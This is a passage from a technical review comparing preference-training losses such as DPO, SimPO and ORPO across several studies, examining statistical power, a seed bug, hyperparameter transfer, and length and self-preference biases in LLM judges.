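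| Loss | TL;DR, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (two-stage) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
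| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (two-stage) | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

No loss clearly beats DPO in any column. ORPO scores 1.4 points higher than DPO with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but each of those scores has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

Some differences among the best losses depend on the test. In another experiment with Mistral 7B, IPO beat SimPO by 24.5% to 23.1% on AlpacaEval 2, but SimPO beat IPO by 22.3% to 15.9% on Arena-Hard. The training data were the same for both tests.

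### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest pattern in the table is between its top four rows and its bottom four. DPO, IPO, SimPO and two-stage ORPO are **pairwise** losses, which depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are **pointwise** losses, with separate terms that push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. (Cal-DPO is a mixture, since it also contains a pairwise term.)

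Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 2. With β = 1, a DPO-style loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313, and an ASFT-style loss is −log σ(3) − log σ(−2) = 2.18. If both scores fall by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, the DPO-style loss stays at 0.313 but the ASFT-style loss drops to 0.95. The ASFT-style loss is pointwise, so it rewards this shift even though the model still prefers the same response by the same margin.

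With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2, by 5.1 points on average. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight losses to label pairwise, and in the Llama results the actual labelling gives the largest average lead. A one-sided permutation test therefore gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest possible with two groups of four.

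That test cannot rule out some other property that the four pairwise losses share. Better evidence comes from losses that use the same score and differ only in how they compare responses. ORPO, which is pairwise, and ASFT, which is pointwise, both use the odds score $o$, and ORPO led by 28.3% to 20.8% with the larger Llama. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from AlphaPO's score. On maths, the pairwise version led by 31.6% to 29.2% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, but only by 29.5% to 29.2% with the smaller Qwen.

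They don't report repeated training runs with different seeds, but for the larger Llama they averaged the results from each loss's three best settings. The lowest average for a pairwise loss was 25.7%, and the highest for a pointwise loss was 22.8%, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the gap.

However, the search may have favoured the pairwise losses. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate tried and might have improved at a lower one. DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so they might also have improved with a wider search.

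### Why the gap depends on difficulty

The separation almost disappears with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. On TL;DR, seven of the eight losses score between 90% and 93%, and on UltraFeedback all eight score between 10% and 12%. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this model finds TL;DR easy and UltraFeedback hard, and that pairwise losses have an advantage mainly at intermediate difficulty.

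They explain this by prompt bias, their term for the average score that a model gives to the responses for one prompt. Unlike pairwise losses, pointwise losses push the model to correct this average. Because the model's capacity is limited, the correction may use capacity that it needs for pairs that are hard to order. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to correct the bias and order the hard pairs. On a very hard task, it can do little of either, so the two kinds of loss perform alike. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, it can correct the bias only by doing worse on the hard pairs.

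A toy experiment supports this account. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained networks with one to eight hidden units to order pairs of numbers. In one version, they added 0.9 to both numbers in a pair for half of the prompts, which created prompt bias without changing the correct order. Without this bias, all the losses reached the same accuracy. With the bias, their accuracies overlapped at one hidden unit, pairwise losses did better at three hidden units, and the results converged again above four.

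The evidence from language models is weaker. In the larger Llama, prompts accounted for more of the variation in scores under pairwise losses, as the explanation predicts, but the results for the smaller Llama were mixed.

The maths results also fit the idea. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, pairwise losses averaged 86.7% and pointwise losses 86.4% on the school problems of GSM8K. On the harder MATH500, the averages were 54.6% for pairwise and 50.8% for pointwise. But Gorbatovski and colleagues give no independent measure of difficulty, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether a new task falls in the range where the choice of loss matters.

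### Twenty variants of DPO on school mathematics

Li's preprint covers about 240 training runs with instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs contain the models' own solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The largest experiment compared 20 losses, including DPO, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds per loss. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems for six of these losses.

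| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li made 19 comparisons with DPO, so a p-value of 0.013, which would usually count as significant, is not enough here. If no variant truly differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 62% (1 − 0.95¹⁹). Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO by this standard, and it is worse.

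The correction is sensible, because otherwise a study that tested enough variants would usually find one that appeared better only by chance. But Li also concludes that changing the loss shifts results by only about 1 point, so developers can safely use plain DPO. That conclusion requires a test sensitive enough to detect small improvements.

### What five seeds can detect

Li writes that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point or more. This means that if a variant were truly 1 point better than DPO, the experiment would show a significant difference 80% of the time. The reported spread doesn't support this claim. The following calculation is this report's, not Li's.

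DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points over seeds. If a variant has the same spread, the standard error of the difference between two five-seed averages is

$$\mathrm{SE}=2.27\times\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\approx1.44\ \text{points}$$

With ten runs, the t-test has 8 degrees of freedom. A p-value below 0.0026 then requires an observed difference of about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points. A variant whose true advantage was 6.2 points would pass only about half the time, since chance would often bring the observed difference below that level. To pass 80% of the time, the true advantage has to be about 5.4 standard errors:

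$$5.4\times1.44\approx7.8\ \text{points}$$

DPO training raised this model's accuracy by 18.6 points, from 31.2% to 49.8%. A variant would have to increase that gain by over 40% for the experiment to reliably detect the improvement. If a variant were truly 1 point better than DPO, the experiment would detect the difference only about 1% of the time.

So the absence of significant winners doesn't mean that the losses perform equally well. At the settings Li used, the results make a 10-point improvement unlikely for most of these variants, but ORPO could still be 4 points better than DPO. Its lead could also be mostly luck, since it is the highest of 19 noisy results.

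### The seed bug

The standard deviations don't measure variation between seeds, because supposedly separate runs performed exactly the same updates. Runs with different seeds should go through the training pairs in different orders. Li's code set the order with PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which uses seed 0 unless the program gives it another, and Li's program didn't. Three DPO runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored 51.18%. A reader could easily mistake the resulting standard deviation of zero for perfect reliability.

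Li found and disclosed the bug, and retrained five methods at this size with three working seeds each. The three corrected DPO runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original figure. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, two corrected DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

It is unclear how far the bug affects the 20-variant experiment. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical loss values for all five seeds, which suggests that those runs were copies. But the results show a spread in accuracy for every loss, even though identical models should score identically because Li's evaluation always picks the most likely next token. If some losses had only one independent run, their p-values mean very little, and the power calculation above overstates the experiment's power.

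The corrected runs also give some reason to think the loss has more than a slight effect. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a gap of 3.2 points before rounding, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points. In the 20-variant experiment, IPO led by 2.6 points. Three seeds per method are too few to be sure, but these results suggest a difference larger than 1 point. Li's lower estimate may come from the runs before the fix, in which DPO, IPO and a method called KTO were within 1.2 points of one another.

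### SimPO's rise from worst to best

In Li's results, SimPO is the worst method at small model sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, using corrected runs where they exist. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring also accepts one found elsewhere in the response. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

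| Model size and scoring | Supervised only | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, strict | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion, strict | 54.4% | 49.1% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion, strict | 18.4% | 14.4% | not run | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion, strict | 76.4% | 83.9% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 7 billion, flexible | 80.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

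With flexible scoring, DPO comes first at 7 billion parameters and SimPO comes fourth of five. Much of SimPO's apparent rise is therefore due to the format of its answers, as Li acknowledges. Format also dominates the results at 3 billion parameters, where the model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring before any of this training.

SimPO's poor results at small sizes may partly reflect its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5. Li describes the settings in the 20-variant experiment as each method's published defaults, but Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO.

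The difference matters because SimPO requires the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token to reach γ/β. With γ = 0.5 and β = 2, this gap is 0.25, so the chosen response's tokens have to be about 1.3 times as likely, on average, as the rejected one's. With Li's settings the gap is 5, and the tokens have to be about 148 times as likely. Almost no pair will meet this, so the loss keeps widening the gap long after the model has ordered the two responses correctly.

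Gorbatovski and colleagues found that SimPO worked best with much higher values of β: 0.5 on TL;DR, 1 or 2 on UltraFeedback, and 20, the largest value they tried, on maths. Their maths models also belonged to the Qwen 2.5 family. A low β can't be the whole explanation, because Li used the same value at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO did well under strict scoring. Larger models may tolerate a low β better, but Li didn't vary β, so the experiment doesn't test this.

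The training procedure also changed with size. Li updated every weight in the smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found similar results. The check is incomplete because Li didn't train a 7-billion-parameter model with every weight updated.

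Differences in scoring could explain much of the two studies' apparent disagreement about SimPO on GSM8K with Qwen 2.5 7B. SimPO ranks first on Li's strict scores but last of the eight losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' results, with 78.9% against DPO's 83.0%. On Li's flexible scores, however, DPO leads SimPO by about 4 points, as it does in Gorbatovski and colleagues' results. The closeness of the two gaps is a coincidence, since the studies used different starting models, training pairs and values of β.

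### The smaller spread on MATH

Li also tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their accuracies differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by at most 0.54 points on MATH, where they ranged from 26.50% to 27.04%. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the models' averages were within 0.47 points of one another. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly within the training distribution.

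All five models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The experiment therefore shows that these models do about equally well on competition problems, but not whether the methods would do equally well if the models were trained on competition problems.

Training on maths pairs can produce larger differences between losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses using a more varied collection of maths problems for training. The gap between the best and worst losses on MATH500 was 4.7 points with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 4.3 points with the smaller one. Their models are much larger than Li's, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

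The 19.3-point gap on GSM8K also overstates how much offline losses differ there, because it is between SimPO and SGRPO, an online method that scored 58.0%. DPO and KTO, the other two preference methods in the MATH test, were only 2.1 points apart on GSM8K.

Li also describes the ranking on MATH as inverted, because SimPO rose from last to second, but the order of the five models could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

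### Broader comparisons

Other studies cover more tests or more runs. In their 2025 survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues (not the group that proposed RPO) used nine preference losses to train four starting models. They followed Meng and colleagues' recipes for UltraFeedback, but tested the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.

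SimPO's clear leads over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 did not recur on these tests. Its average score was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than DPO's with three of the starting models and 0.8 points higher with the fourth. The training recipes were largely the same in both cases, so the choice of test probably accounts for much of the change.

No loss improved on the instruction-tuned Mistral's starting average of 34.9%, and the best loss raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3's average by 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across seeds, so small differences in this comparison could be noise.

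In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested preference training on 13 benchmarks in three settings: after a supervised stage, without one, and starting from an instruction-tuned model. They found that it improved mathematical problem-solving but gave limited gains on complex reasoning, and that a smaller subset of the training data often gave nearly the best results. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that the study used one model scale and a fixed β. Li adds that it lacked repeated seeds and any correction for multiple comparisons. The study is therefore more useful for judging where preference training helps at all than for ranking losses.

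Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared algorithms across several tasks, rewards and hyperparameters. Li counts 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, which would average about 200 runs per algorithm, enough to test many more settings than Li's five runs per variant. Li also notes that the study used a single model scale, so it cannot show whether the ranking changes with model size.

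### Why the studies disagree about ORPO

ORPO did well in some of these comparisons and badly in others.

| Study | Training | Test | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | One stage, Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Separate supervised stage and tuned β, Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.3% | 26.8% |
| Li | From an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 53.9% | 49.8% |
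| Liu and colleagues | From a fine-tuned Mistral 7B base model | Average of six tests | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | From an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B | Average of six tests | 32.6% | 34.2% |

DPO's two scores in Gorbatovski and colleagues' rows differ because the earlier supervised training used different data and the search covered different settings.

ORPO's supervised loss, which trains directly on correct solutions, could explain part of the pattern and may account for most of ORPO's lead over DPO. In Li's corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters, supervised training alone scored 54.4%, about the same as ORPO. DPOP, which came second among the variants, adds a penalty that keeps the chosen response likely. SimPO and AlphaPO, which have neither a reference model nor a supervised loss, came last.

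The maths results in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study are consistent with this. When they moved the supervised term from ORPO's loss to an earlier stage that every method shared, ORPO and DPO performed about equally. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares open-ended responses, keeping the term seems to have hurt performance. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that a high likelihood for chosen responses helps on factual questions but not necessarily in open-ended conversation.

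The survey fits this explanation less well. About 60% of ORPO's lead with the Mistral base model came from IFEval, a test of instruction following on which ORPO scored 28.4% and DPO 11.1%. In Liu and colleagues' results with the Llama 3 base model, ORPO's average was fourth, at 34.5%, behind SLiC-HF at 35.1%, though they write that it was the highest. With the instruction-tuned Mistral, ORPO had the lowest average of all nine losses. That model had already had extensive supervised training, so further supervised training may have added little.

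A direct test would train ORPO with and without its supervised term, from both kinds of starting model, on maths pairs and on conversation pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared ORPO with and without this term, but only on conversation data and with one model.

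## How hyperparameters and scoring methods change the ranking

A loss can look better or worse than DPO because of how researchers chose the hyperparameters for each or how they scored the responses. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of hyperparameters alone by training models with DPO at many combinations of β and learning rate.

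Mahadik and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After a supervised stage, each run made one pass through Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset of about 259,000 preference pairs. They trained every model size with the same nine settings (three learning rates, each with three values of β) and between one and nine additional ones. They then scored the models on eleven benchmarks. In the four chat benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an estimated Elo rating), a judge compares open-ended responses. The seven static benchmarks, such as GSM8K and multiple-choice science questions, have answers a program can check.

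### How much a poor setting costs

Elo ratings put models on a scale where a gap of Δ points implies a win rate of

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best model should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO scored 176 points above the starting model, a win rate of 73.3%. If the best setting produced that gain, the worst setting left the model about 119 points below where it started.

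Suppose a team renames DPO "method A", tries it at 16 settings, and compares the best result with DPO at one setting borrowed from another paper. The two losses are identical, but A will lead by however much the borrowed setting falls short of A's best, which could be nearly 300 points. A new loss that wins 55% of its direct comparisons with DPO is only 35 points ahead, so a 35-point lead over an untuned baseline is very weak evidence that the new loss is better.

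Some of the 295-point gap is due to chance, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of many noisy ratings. If 16 settings were equally good and each rating had an independent error of 30 points, the highest and lowest would still differ by about 106 points on average. Noise of that size could not produce the whole gap.

### Moving a setting to another dataset

Mahadik and colleagues tested whether developers can avoid tuning by reusing a setting that worked on another dataset. They repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback with the same starting models.

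They put all eleven benchmarks on a common scale and averaged them, then measured how much a borrowed setting loses with normalised regret:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\text{best score}-\text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score}-\text{worst score}}$$

If the nine settings score between −1.1 and 0.9, a setting that scores 0.4 has a regret of 0.25. The best setting has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1, so a regret of 1 can be a small absolute loss if all nine settings perform about equally.

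The table gives the best setting on each dataset, with learning rates in millionths, and the regret from using it on the other.

| Parameters | Best on Dolci: learning rate, β | Best on UltraFeedback: learning rate, β | Regret, Dolci's setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's setting on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
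| 4 billion | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the DPO setting that did best on Dolci was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. A researcher who tuned DPO carefully on Dolci and reused that setting for a baseline on UltraFeedback would therefore have ended up with the weakest of the nine DPO models.

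The amount of training may explain part of this reversal. One pass through the data took about 2,031 updates on Dolci and about 469 on UltraFeedback. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives almost the same total for a rate of 1 millionth on Dolci (0.0020) and 4 millionths on UltraFeedback (0.0019), so the larger models may have done best with a similar total weight change on both datasets. This would not explain why the best β also changed. Researchers could separate the effect of the data's content from that of its quantity by training on a random subset of Dolci with as many pairs as UltraFeedback.

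The comparison also covers only two datasets. Every winner on Dolci used the lowest β in the table's grid, and every winner on UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate, so the best settings could lie outside the tested range.

### Moving a setting to another model

Settings didn't transfer reliably between model sizes either. Mahadik and colleagues compared the rankings of the nine shared settings across models using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings were similar for the two smallest models (0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82). But every correlation between a small model and a large one was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. With nine settings, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.35 about a third of the time by chance, so the weaker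 values are little evidence by themselves.

The best learning rate mostly fell as the models grew, but individual settings behaved irregularly. Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 was the best of the nine shared settings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, almost the worst at 4 billion (regret 0.997), and fairly good at 8 billion (regret 0.29). Each setting had only one training run, so some of this irregularity may be noise.

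Models of similar size from different families did not always have similar rankings. The rankings for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models had a correlation of −0.40 on the average of all benchmarks.

These results make it more plausible that Li's fixed β for SimPO suited the largest model better than the smaller ones, although Mahadik and colleagues did not test SimPO.

### Why validation loss is a poor guide

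Developers often choose settings by validation loss, which is the training loss computed on pairs held out from training. This requires no new responses and no judge, but it led to poor choices for DPO. Across the five Qwen3 sizes, the setting with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. At 0.6 billion parameters, that setting performed worst on the chat benchmarks.

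Because β appears in the DPO loss, two runs that produce the same model can have different validation losses. Suppose runs with β = 0.01 and β = 0.04 produce the same model, and a held-out pair has ρ = 4. The DPO loss on that pair, −log σ(βρ), is 0.673 for the first run and 0.616 for the second, so ranking by validation loss would put the second run first.

Comparing only settings with the same β removes this problem, but the loss still didn't predict quality reliably. Its correlation with the average score across all benchmarks ranged from −0.67 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.67 at 14 billion. DPO's training loss didn't track the win rate in the earlier TL;DR experiments either.

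β doesn't distort ranking accuracy (the share of pairs the model orders correctly) in this way. Mahadik and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on the training pairs. Among settings with the same β, it correlated almost perfectly with quality at the two smallest model sizes (0.95 and 1.00) but not at the larger ones (−0.23, −0.40 and 0.11). A researcher who checked only small models could have concluded that accuracy was a reliable guide to quality.

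Validation loss was better for choosing settings in an earlier search over wider ranges of β and learning rate. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on the static benchmarks but 0.39 on the chat benchmarks. These runs used a different supervised stage, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from the later search. Validation loss may help to choose settings for static benchmarks, but there is little evidence here for using it to choose a chat model.

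Evaluating reward models by held-out accuracy has a similar problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the true standard for the others. A reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.61 with the quality of the language model trained on it with PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality.

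### What benchmarks and short runs can show

If validation loss is unreliable, developers have to score responses, and their choice of benchmark affects which setting scores best. The table shows Spearman correlations between the rankings of settings on different chat benchmarks, and between the rankings on different static benchmarks. The last column shows the correlation between rankings on the average of all benchmarks after 600 updates, about 30% of training, and the final rankings.

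| Parameters | Among chat benchmarks | Among static benchmarks | After 30% of training, with final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.63 |

The static benchmarks test different skills, so their low agreement doesn't mean they are bad tests. A setting that improves mathematics may do nothing for common-sense reasoning. The best settings for the static benchmarks also differed from the best settings for chat. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate was ten times as high for the static benchmarks. If a team tunes methods on chat and then tests them on mathematics, the results may not show which method is better for mathematics.

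Short runs are a promising way to reduce the compute needed for tuning. Training the 14-billion-parameter model at 17 settings took 2,809 GPU-hours, or about 165 per setting. If a developer trains nine settings to 30% and finishes only the best two, the total compute is equal to 4.1 full runs instead of nine. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that was best after 600 updates was also best at the end.

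But the early ranking isn't always reliable. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat ranking after 96 updates had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, rising to 0.72 after 144 updates. The early and final checkpoints also come from the same training run, so a lucky run can look good at both points. The correlations therefore don't show how well a short run would predict a new run with a different seed.

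### What counts as a fairly tuned baseline

A baseline is fairly tuned if researchers give it the same search budget as the new method, search a range of hyperparameters that suits its loss, and choose among them on held-out data. Published comparisons often don't meet at least one of these conditions.

The search budget should include every run, including discarded ones. DPO has two main settings, β and the learning rate, while SimPO also has the margin γ. A team with 12 runs per method could try DPO at four learning rates and three values of β, and SimPO at 12 combinations of all three settings. If it instead tried three values of γ with each of the 12 DPO combinations, SimPO would get 36 runs and three times as many chances to do well as DPO.

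The hyperparameter search method should also be the same. Mahadik and colleagues simulated searches by interpolating between their finished runs. With a budget of about 16 full runs, methods that use earlier results to choose the next setting generally beat random search, though not for every method and way of interpolating. With a budget of about two runs, they detected no difference.

Each loss needs its own search range, since a β of 0.1 is ordinary for DPO but very low for SimPO. If the best setting tested is at the edge of the range, as it was for several losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, researchers should extend the range before treating that setting as optimal.

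Held-out data here means prompts that researchers use only to choose settings. They then compare the methods on other prompts, which removes the advantage of a setting that happened to suit those used to choose it. This doesn't remove luck in training, but retraining each method at its chosen setting with new seeds would correct for that luck.

The sweep by Mahadik and colleagues covers only DPO, so it can't show which losses would gain most from fair tuning or which are least sensitive to their settings.

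### Length bias and the AlpacaEval correction

Even with fair tuning, a method can win by exploiting the judge. Judges often favour longer responses, and preference training often makes responses longer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how response length affects win rate by changing only the instruction about length. GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's fixed opponent, scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information. Some of the short answers may have been worse, but a benchmark is easy to exploit if one line of instruction can change the score by 41 points.

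Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. If $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=m+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right)+d$$

where $m$ describes the model's general strength against the opponent, ΔL is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d$ depends on the instruction. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge rewards length. The function tanh levels off, so extra length matters less once a response is already much longer. The corrected win rate comes from the same equation with the length term set to zero.

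Suppose $m$ is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and $d$ is 0. When the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term adds 0.61 and the model wins 55% of the time. Without the length term, it would win 40%.

The correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses, from 0.94 to 0.98.

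Correcting for response length can also change the order of models. A Mistral model trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16 had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its responses were on average 2.3 times as long. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's length correction works only if each model gives both long and short responses. If a model's responses are always much longer than the opponent's, the regression cannot separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, so an offline loss that makes every response very long could keep some of its unfair advantage after the correction.

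Responses that barely answer the prompt, such as the same text every time, might also win comparisons. Dubois and colleagues tested a related trick by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where the full response was much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but a simple version of the length correction raised it to 25.9% because it treated the losses as an effect of short length. Adding a penalty on φ reduced this to 12.2%. Useless text could therefore still gain from the correction, although this test doesn't show that a constant answer could win most comparisons.

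### Judges' preference for their own style

Judges can also favour responses that resemble their own. Dubois and colleagues had three models each judge the same responses against GPT-4 Turbo's.

Each row of the table gives one judge's win rates for the four models tested.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
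| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large scored 12.8 points higher when it judged its own responses than when GPT-4 Turbo judged them. But the other three models also scored about 7 points higher on average with Mistral Large as the judge, so its preference for its own responses is probably closer to 6 points. The four models ranked in the same order under every judge.

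This is reassuring when models differ a lot, as these do. But offline losses often differ by only a few points, so a bias of 6 points could reverse their ranking. GPT-4 wrote some of UltraFeedback's responses, so a loss that keeps the chosen responses likely might make a model write more like GPT-4, and a GPT-4 judge could then favour that model for its style. None of the comparisons so far isolates this effect.

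### How well judges agree with people and correct answers

Agreement between judges and people depends heavily on the task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an influential 2023 result of over 80% agreement, but recent studies have found both higher and lower figures.

In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), which tests time-series analysis, a judge and a human annotator labelled the same 300 outputs. They agreed 94.5% of the time on whether an answer covered the required points and 98.4% on whether its claims were faithful, but only 76.0% on its quality. Checking an answer against a reference seems to be much easier for a judge than deciding how good it is.

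*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a judge with 288 people who assessed arguments. The judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed 56.0% of the time. When people disagree this often, no judge could closely match most individuals, so the majority is a better standard. Even a high agreement rate may not be meaningful, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people sometimes answer questions on which they have no stable view.

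In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using English prompts and votes from Chatbot Arena for 20 models of fairly similar strength. They measured how well judges agreed with the votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The prompted judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 prompts themselves, in French and English, they reached only 0.2. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how subjective the votes are.

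With two equally common options and no ties, a kappa of 0.17 means the judge and people agree about 59% of the time. Suppose that people prefer method A's responses to method B's 60% of the time, and that the judge's disagreements with them are random. The judge would then prefer A only 51.7% of the time. With 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the judge could easily put B ahead. More prompts would reduce this kind of error, but not a consistent bias towards B.

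Lushtaku and colleagues also used judges to estimate each model's Elo rating, and the estimates differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. An error that large would rarely hide a 295-point gap, but it is larger than the 35-point lead of a method that wins 55% of comparisons. Two models with the same starting point may share some of the error, which would make comparisons between them more accurate.

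Tasks with checkable answers avoid subjective votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gave each judge one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt, both from the same model, and counted how often it chose the correct one.

| Judge | Judging prompt | MATH | Programming (MBPP-Plus) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | Arena-Hard | 86% | 54% | 68% |
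| Claude 3.5 | AlpacaEval | 63% | 52% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | Arena-Hard | 81% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval | 64% | 52% | 56% |

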